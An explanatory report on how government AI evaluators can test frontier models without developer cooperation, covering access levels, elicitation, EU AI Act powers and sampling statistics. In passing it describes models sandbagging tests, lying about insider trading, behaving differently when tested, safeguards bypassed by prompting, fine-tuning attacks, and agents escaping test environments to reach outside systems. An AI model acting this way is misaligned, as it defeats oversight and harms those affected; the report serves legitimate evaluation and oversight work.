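# What public-sector evaluators need to study frontier AI models without lab cooperation

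## State evaluators and what it means to work without the developer

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A small number of companies train such models. Since late 2023, governments have set up public bodies to test them, starting with the United Kingdom. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since done the same, including France and Japan.

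A state evaluator (a government body that tests AI models, or experts acting for one) usually depends on the company whose model it examines. That company, the developer, trained the model and controls access to it, so it can decide whether outsiders see the model before release and on what terms. This problem already existed when the UK government founded the first such body. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding paper, noted that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. A state evaluator that can work only with the developer's permission solves only part of this problem.

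### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation starts with a question, which may be whether the model can do something dangerous (capability), whether its protections against misuse work (safeguards), or what it does when nobody is steering it closely (behaviour). The evaluator then needs tasks that test this, a way to elicit the model's best performance, a scoring rule, and a report for someone who can act on the results.

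The UK body's early work includes an example of each kind. On capability, the AI Safety Institute (2024) put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Question sets like this are easy to run and broad but shallow, and the institute used them mainly to decide what to study in more depth. On safeguards, it worked with the company Faculty AI and found that users could get past a model's protections immediately with basic prompting. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and sometimes the protections never triggered. On behaviour, its partner Apollo Research built a simulated trading firm, told a model that insider trading was illegal, put it under financial pressure and then gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its simulated manager. The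 institute described this as a single demonstration that does not show how often such behaviour occurs in real use.

Other techniques take more resources. In red-teaming, domain experts spend long sessions with a model, probing what it can do and trying to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies measure how much further a person gets with the model than with existing tools such as web search. In agent evaluations, the tester gives the model tools and a goal and watches how far it gets with little supervision.

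Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples). A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator failed to elicit it, so weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The UK government's founding paper listed this "evaluation-capability gap" as a research problem.

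How evaluators score a model also limits what they can conclude. When the security firm Trail of Bits helped the institute study whether language models make cyber-attacks easier for novices, its experts split an attack into separate tasks and scored the models against expert performance. Nobody measured how people did without a model, so the study could support only the cautious conclusion that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks.

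### Ways of reaching a model

A model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer or a host it has chosen, usually through an API, an interface that lets outside software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs.

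Evaluators also distinguish how deep their access goes:

- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. The microbiology test needs no more than this.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internals or controls, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its possible outputs, or a limited form of fine-tuning.
- **White-box access** opens up everything: the model's internal states, its gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result), and the freedom to modify the model.

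Depth of access and independence from the developer are separate. A developer can grant deep access on terms that forbid publication, while an ordinary customer with black-box access may be able to publish whatever they find.

### Three public bodies

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it made an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was renamed in February 2025. The responsible minister told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected the institute's work, which had never centred on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute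 Transition* read a new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign of a shift towards military and national security uses. In the UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, the minister also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government divided up that department's functions and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records. UK AISI is not a regulator. It cannot legally require a company to hand over a model, and it takes no responsibility for decisions to release one.

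The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, when leading companies had voluntarily agreed to share details of their models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the department was reforming and renaming the institute, which stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Carvao (2025) saw this as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name.

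The centre's name changed again in autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Within two weeks, press reports were using the centre's new name, which now heads its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Under the mandate on that page, CAISI is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate also covers foreign adversaries' systems, including a search for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

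CAISI is in a weak position. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and it has no permanent leader. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in law.

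The AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) set it up within the directorate-general for communication networks, content and technology. Its tasks include building tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, and investigating possible breaches of the rules for those models under the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. The Act allows the Commission to evaluate models, request information from their developers and impose sanctions, as the European Commission's *European AI Office* explains. The founding decision also tasked the office with supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI, so it both promotes the industry and regulates part of it.

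### Four relations to a developer

Under *voluntary access*, the developer gives the evaluator access to a model and can withdraw it. UK AISI and CAISI get access to models before public release this way. An evaluator can also lose access for reasons that have little to do with either party. In autumn 2026, for example, UK AISI lost its early access for 17 days after the White House made a request to the developers.

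*Compelled access* depends on a law. The AI Office has one, and the British government has begun to seek one. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause, tabled in October 2026, that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms. Evaluators with such powers don't need the developer's consent, but they still need its participation, because someone at the company has to open the account, find the documents and explain what they mean.

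An evaluator can also *buy access as an ordinary customer*. This requires no special agreement, and the developer doesn't have to know that a government is among its users. But every input passes through servers that the developer or its hosting provider runs.

Finally, the *state can hold the weights itself* and run the model on its own machines. It can do this without anyone's permission only with open-weight models. CAISI has assessed one of them, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Such models trail the frontier, though not by much. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

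What stays in the developer's hands differs from one relation to the next:

| Relation | Model version | Information | Time | Tools | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary access | Developer offers it | Developer decides what to share | Developer can set the start and the end | Those the developer agrees to provide | Depends on the agreement, which may give the developer a right of review |
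| Compelled access | Authority names it, developer supplies it | Developer must answer, but knows best what there is to ask for | Authority sets it, developer may contest or delay | Authority demands them, developer sets them up | Authority decides, within the law on confidentiality |
| Access as a customer | Whatever is on sale, and the developer can alter or retire it | Public documents only | As long as the account stays open | Those the API offers and the terms of use allow | No review, though terms of use may set limits |
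| Weights held by the state | Developer chose what to release, but cannot alter a downloaded copy | Public documents only | No control | No control beyond the licence | No control beyond the licence |

### The case for cooperation

An evaluator that works only with models it can download will miss the ones that matter most for an early warning, because those are unreleased and only their developers have them. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists early access among the institute's main resources, along with a privileged view of how companies build their models and a chance to support their decisions on safety. If testers find a flaw before release, the developer can still fix it before anyone exploits it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

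Developers also know what went into the training data, which prompts and tools bring out a model's best performance, and what earlier versions did in internal tests. All of this bears directly on elicitation, and outsiders would need weeks to rediscover it, if they could at all. Voluntary cooperation can also give evaluators access where the law may not. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs pointed out that firms in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

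The same MPs called the institute's work invaluable and said that voluntary cooperation had made it possible. But they noted that such cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own. Relying on developers can also expose sensitive knowledge, a problem the MPs did not raise in that passage. The UK government argued in its founding paper that only governments can run tests on national security, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge. If the model sits on the developer's servers, the evaluator may have to send some of that knowledge there to run the test. State evaluators should accept cooperation when developers offer it, but they also need a way to study models without it.

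### Five questions about independence

An independent finding is a result that the developer could not shape, stop or withhold, and that others can check. Five questions test for it:

1. Who chose the model and version? A developer that picks the version can offer one that differs from what the public will use.
2. Who set the questions and methods?
3. Who could watch, limit or stop the tests? A developer that can read the inputs learns what worries the state, and one that controls the account can end the work.
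4. Who could change or block publication?
5. Can someone else repeat the work?

In 2024, UK AISI described itself as "an independent evaluator", but it was more independent in some respects than in others. It chose which models to test by its own estimate of their risk, based partly on the computing power used to train them, but it could choose only from the unreleased models that developers would show it. It developed its own tests, but a developer could withdraw a closed model. It planned to publish only some of its results and to restrict proprietary information, which protects the developer, as well as sensitive and national security information. It also kept the details of its methods confidential, so outsiders could not repeat its work.

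Governments, as well as developers, can suppress an evaluator's results. CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on models by August 2026, when members of Congress began asking why. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this could lead to findings being altered or toned down in deference to the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The fourth question is therefore worth asking about the evaluator's own government as well as the company.

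The fifth question conflicts with good testing practice. UK AISI had a sound reason to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. But the institute does publish Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes already use it. A second public body could therefore receive the secret questions in confidence and run them with the same software. It would also need the same model, and a version behind an API is available only as long as the developer keeps it running. A downloaded copy of the weights avoids this problem.

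## Deciding how much access a question requires

An evaluator should seek the least access that can answer its question. Deeper access takes longer to arrange and exposes more of the developer's secrets. It also gives the developer more say in the work, unless the state already holds the weights. But with too little access, an evaluator may miss a danger and wrongly declare the model safe.

How much access a question requires depends largely on its answer. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model can break into a certain type of server. If the model does so once, in a test that the evaluator can check, black-box access was enough. If the model fails, the evaluator has learned only that these prompts and tools did not work on this occasion. It is therefore much easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one, but a decision to leave a model alone usually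 depends on showing that it lacks one.

Evaluators can decide how much access they need by first writing the intended finding in one sentence. They then list every other explanation for the same test result and look for the least demanding technique that would rule out each one. If the developer refuses the access that one of those techniques needs, the evaluator has to narrow the finding. For example, "the model cannot plan this attack" might become "the model did not plan this attack in 500 attempts with its safeguards on".

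### Why a low score can mislead

Apart from a real lack of ability, the most ordinary explanation for a low score is weak elicitation. A bug in the test software has the same effect. Evaluators can often fix both with more time and better engineering, without deeper access.

Refusals are another cause. A model may be able to do a task but refuse, or a filter outside the model may block the answer. Transcripts usually show an open refusal, but not what the model would have done otherwise. To find that out, the evaluator needs a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse harmful requests.

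Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes several ways it could arise. A model might hold back for strategic reasons. A developer might try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it. Someone might also train a model to fail tests of dangerous capabilities, and an evaluator working without the developer's cooperation can't assume the developer hasn't done this.

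A model may also detect that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models behaved differently under evaluation. Tests of behaviour are the most affected, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass. Repeating the test doesn't help if every run contains the same clue. The evaluator has to make the test more like ordinary use, or look for signs of detection in the model's written reasoning or internal states.

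### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time available for testing. Information means details of the training data, the set-up of the deployed product, the developer's test results and the safeguards.

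More model access, information or time can partly make up for less of another. Output probabilities, for example, give steadier estimates from fewer samples, which helps a team with little time. But a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) is very hard to find through inputs and outputs alone, even for someone who has the whole training dataset. And a team with three days to test will not get through a large set of internal documents.

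Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Inputs and outputs, written reasoning, versions from earlier in training, a helpful-only model, a switch for the safety filters | Adds output probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Adds internal states, gradients, direct access to the filters, and fine-tuning towards any objective |
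| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, available tools, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds tool and sampling settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
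| Suggested use | Minor updates, or models that pose low risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

AL1 provides more access than its usual label, "black-box", implies. Ordinary customers of a closed model rarely get a helpful-only version or the option to turn off the filters, so an evaluator that buys its access gets less than AL1 provides. An evaluator that downloads an open-weight model has the model access of AL3, apart from any filters on the developer's servers, but may know less about the training data than it would under AL1.

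The access levels also have no agreed definitions. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded study from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but places system prompts and raw written reasoning in AL2. An evaluator should therefore report what its testers could do as well as the level.

### The EU Code's terms for outside evaluators

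The levels are partly an attempt to interpret the word "appropriate" in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code offers developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign it promise testers adequate access, which includes, "as appropriate", internal states, gradients and a helpful-only model. The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to the more innovative methods.

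That is their reading, and the code itself contains no access levels. They also warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. Best practice is defined as whatever developers accept among themselves as best, so the standard could stay low if they all gave little access.

The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for designing, debugging, running and analysing tests for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a minimum, although the code's wording is softer. Evaluators have often had far less time.

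A company that has signed the European Commission's code must bring in independent outside evaluators before releasing a model. It can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and the company does not control its conclusions. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission.

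After release, companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the test data without permission, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service on purpose. A company can delay publication by at most 30 business days, barring exceptional cases. These are good terms, but the company sets the selection criteria and chooses the evaluators, so a state body can't count on being chosen.

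### What deeper access adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the original case for giving auditors access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. They pointed out that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and that black-box testers can't study a model separately from its filters or trace a fault to its cause. They also noted that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to an open model, then tried them on the closed one. The paper is a survey that reports no new experiments, and some of its strongest examples come from image recognition. Later studies have tested parts of the argument on language models.

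Output probabilities are the smallest step up. Without them, an evaluator sees only the token (a word or part of a word) that the model picked. Two models may both get a multiple-choice question wrong, even though one gave the right option a probability of 45% and the other 2%. With the probabilities, the evaluator can see this difference without asking the same question hundreds of times.

The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) started with a small open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used eight methods to remove its knowledge of potentially dangerous biology and saved eight versions from each method. Adding one publicly available model brought the total to 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that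 changed the model's weights or internal states. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

A black-box tester could badly misjudge the most successful removal method. The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. After the removal it scored 26%, about what it would get by guessing, and the best prompt attack raised this to only 28%. The best attack that modified the model brought the score back to 66%. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, which was probably too little for the model to learn the subject from scratch.

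UK AISI staff on the team also tried prompt attacks they had kept secret from their co-authors. Fine-tuning did at least as well as these attacks on 60 of the 65 models. But all the models came from one small original, which Che and colleagues knew had once had the knowledge. An evaluator who fine-tunes an unfamiliar model will find it harder to tell whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one.

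Researchers have since begun to standardise such tests. *TamperBench* (2026) combines attacks and defences in one toolkit. It measures whether a modified model still refuses harmful requests and how much general ability it has kept. The second measure matters because a model that complies with every request but can no longer write coherently poses little threat.

Access to internal states has given less dependable results. Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team. The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers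 that look for signs of deception in a model's internal states. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and accusing all three harmless ones.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than chance. But after fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test, every sandbagging model performed at its full level. Fine-tuning on other tasks did not have this effect. Some of the harmless models improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

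Fine-tuning thus worked well for finding out what a model could do, but poorly for detecting whether it was hiding something. Knowing what a model can do is often enough for an evaluator concerned with danger. Even the finding about capability needs some caution, because models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being trained to, and the study involved only ten models and one blue team.

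### Matching questions to access

Hurel and colleagues found no widely accepted framework that links types of evaluation to types of access, so the matches below are a matter of judgement. They build on Casper and colleagues' pairing of techniques with access and on the kinds of information that Charnock and colleagues list.

| Question | Least model access | Information needed | What may stay open |
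| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can it do this task? | For "yes", black-box access with suitable tools. For "no", a helpful-only model and fine-tuning | Best known prompts and tools, results of internal tests | Whether better elicitation would have succeeded |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Black-box access to the version in public use. Fine-tuning as well if users can modify the model | List of safeguards, known weaknesses, filter thresholds | Attacks that nobody has tried |
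| Does it hide an ability? | Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same task, with internal states as supporting evidence | Training history, results from earlier versions | Whether a gain shows hiding or learning |
| Did dangerous material go into its training? | None is sufficient | The data itself or a controlled search of it, and the filtering rules | Material that the search terms miss |
| How often does it misbehave? | Black-box access with many queries, or output probabilities for specific wordings | How people use the model | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |

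The question about training data doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because even full access to a model's weights doesn't let an evaluator reconstruct the list of documents it was trained on. The model's answers can suggest what the training data included, but a state evaluator without the developer's records should instead ask what information the model contains.

Even full access has limits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend access in proportion to an audit's scope and the confidence it aims for. They describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

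### A worked example: rare behaviour

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 queries. If p is this rate and n is the number of test queries, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 queries this gives 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the evaluator needs about 30,000 queries, the n for which 0.9999^n equals 0.05. A service that handles a million similar queries a day would produce the behaviour about 100 times daily.

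By the same formula, an evaluator who sees no failures in 1,000 queries can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. That upper limit is still 30 times the rate in the example.

The calculation assumes that the test queries are independent random draws from the kind of use that matters, and that the rate of the behaviour stays constant. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as elsewhere and that the scoring catches every instance. Evaluators can easily break the first assumption by reusing prompts. Suppose they run 100 prompts 300 times each, for 30,000 queries in total. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour every time, and only such prompts trigger the behaviour, the chance that the 100 include one is only about 1%.

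Output probabilities can reduce the amount of sampling needed when particular words identify the behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measured how likely a model was to answer a prompt with a specific harmful sentence. One pass through the model gives that probability, however small, so the evaluator doesn't have to sample until the sentence appears. But a model can give the same harmful help in countless other wordings. Long chains of reasoning or series of actions also have too many possible paths for this method, so evaluators still have to sample them.

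Jones and colleagues also used these probabilities to forecast behaviour in much larger sets of queries. They converted each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores. Among such extreme values, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fitted a line and extended it. In 86% of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the estimated risk from the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true figure. That precision is enough to guide further testing but hardly enough to certify a model. The method also requires test queries that resemble real use, and because the line is fitted to only ten points, an unlucky sample can distort the forecast.

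### Immature methods and leaked secrets

One argument against deeper access is that black-box tests already measure what matters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, but also argues that AI systems are well suited to black-box testing, since testers can easily repeat queries and the results match how the system behaves in practice. This is a good reason to always test the public version with its filters on, but a weaker reason to run only black-box tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in practice.

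The false alarms in the sandbagging game also support the criticism that white-box methods are immature, at least for probes and other attempts to interpret internal states. Casper and colleagues conceded that such methods were imperfect. Fine-tuning is much less open to this criticism. An evaluator with limited bargaining power should therefore ask for a helpful-only model first, then for fine-tuning and output probabilities, and for internal states last. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 feasible for developers today, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

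Developers worry more about leaks. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and an evaluator's notes on defeating the safeguards would help an attacker. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the test ends.

Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already manage such risks. Financial auditors have a legal duty of confidentiality, and international inspectors examine nuclear facilities on site. AI evaluators could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. They add that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk to some secrets than evaluators would, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

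A secure room or a special interface largely addresses concerns about leaks, but it leaves the developer in control of the test. An open-weight model's weights are already public and need no protection, although the evaluator still has to guard any dangerous abilities it brings out.

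## Securing legal authority to demand access

The developer of a closed model can refuse any access an evaluator requests unless a law requires it to agree. In the European Union, the AI Act has let the AI Office demand documents and models from developers since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine those that refuse. But by early December 2026 the AI Office had used only the mildest of its new powers. Evaluators in the United Kingdom and the United States have no comparable power.

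### The EU procedure

The procedure starts with a *request for information* under Article 91 of the Act. The AI Office can ask for technical documentation, summaries of training data, model reports and other evidence of compliance (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It also uses this request to get the training records that access to a model can't replace. If a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

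The AI Office can evaluate a model itself on either of two grounds, according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It may check whether a developer complies with the Act if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The second ground doesn't require the information to be insufficient, so in an emergency the office could start a risk investigation without waiting for answers. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, but it doesn't need the Board's approval.

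The office may then hold a *structured dialogue* with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This can stop the office from demanding the wrong thing, but it also gives the developer early notice of the test.

Finally, the Commission issues an *access decision*, which must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. The Commission can do the testing itself or appoint outside experts who are independent of the developer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what it can demand. The regulation is dated 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the powers took effect.

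### What an access decision can demand

Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, the Commission must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. It may also set minimum standards for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much the model can process in a given time). Without such standards, a developer could comply by providing an interface too slow to be useful. The 30,000 queries needed to find a one-in-10,000 behaviour take 50 hours at ten queries a minute, but about three weeks at one.

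The regulation lists several kinds of access. It doesn't explain what each is for, but an evaluator could use them roughly as follows:

| Access named in Article 2 | What an evaluator could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| API | Run black-box tests |
| Internal access | Reach versions and tools that customers never see |
| Source code | Study the filters and other software around the model |
| Model weights | Fine-tune the model, read its internal states and compute gradients |
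| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version is running and what the servers record |
| Inspecting and modifying the system state during use | Follow a long task from the inside and alter it, for example to remove a clue that reveals the test |

Access may extend to everything the developer's own employees have, and the wording could allow more. The list doesn't mention helpful-only models or fine-tuning, but the Commission can ask for them if the developer's safety staff use them. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, which should rule out suspending the evaluator's account or capping its usage too tightly.

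This access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so the Commission should be ready to explain why a question requires the weights if an API might do. "Access to model weights" also doesn't clearly mean a copy on the state's own machines, so a developer could offer to let officials work with the weights on its servers instead. Article 92 of the Act mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", while weights appear only in the implementing regulation. A developer could therefore argue in court that the Commission has given itself more power than the legislators granted, although "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to make this case difficult to win.

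The regulation also allows the Commission to require the developer to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise, an evaluator working on the developer's servers would reveal its test questions to the developer. The Commission would have to trust the company that logging was off, or use its access to the hosting infrastructure to check. It would also need to keep complete records of its own, because nobody else would have any if a test went wrong.

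### Fines and emergency orders

A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion. The same limits apply to ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but this doesn't match Article 101.

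The Commission can demand information and access without opening formal proceedings. Before fining a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must impose any fine within five years of the conduct in question. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

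Article 5(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens proceedings, including an order that keeps a model off the EU market. The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

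Refusing to comply with an access decision would itself be a breach. If the Commission also had evidence of an urgent danger, it could therefore block a model that the developer would not let it test. This threat probably matters more to a large company than a fine that might arrive years later. The Commission has other ways to keep a model off the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that after the incidents described below, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

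### First uses of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

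Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how they monitor use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. Some developers of advanced models received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

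The AI Office made a second round of requests after a series of accidents. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

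According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked for information on every instance in which a model had breached containment, including whether the breach had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

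No access decision under Article 92 had become public by 6 December 2026. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. They could lead to fines but would not by themselves give the AI Office access to a model.

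Written answers are a poor substitute for testing because the office can check them only against what it already knows. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act required such a report. Several campaign groups have since written an open letter, which Uuk summarises, urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines, and to build the EU's capacity to verify what developers say.

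The AI Office is still working out how to use deep access. On 27 November it invited proposals for a workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* include which internal models and logs the evaluators should see, how to resolve disputes over scope, and when a developer may redact or delay a report. The workshop is due in January 2027, five months after the powers began.

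### Britain and the United States

UK AISI can get a right of access only through legislation. In October 2026, Smith reported a clause on inspecting AI companies, which was then still a proposal. Its value would depend on whether it covered developers and servers abroad. To cover them, a British law would have to impose its duties on anyone who offers a model in the UK, as EU law does for models offered in the EU.

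In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

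Export controls can stop a company from supplying a model, but don't give an evaluator the right to test it. They work as leverage, since a company that has just lost its best products for 19 days will be reluctant to refuse the next request for access. Access obtained this way may be deep, but the evaluator can't count on it because no published rule fixes what the developer must provide, for how long or for what purpose. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the government was still withholding details of the framework in early November.

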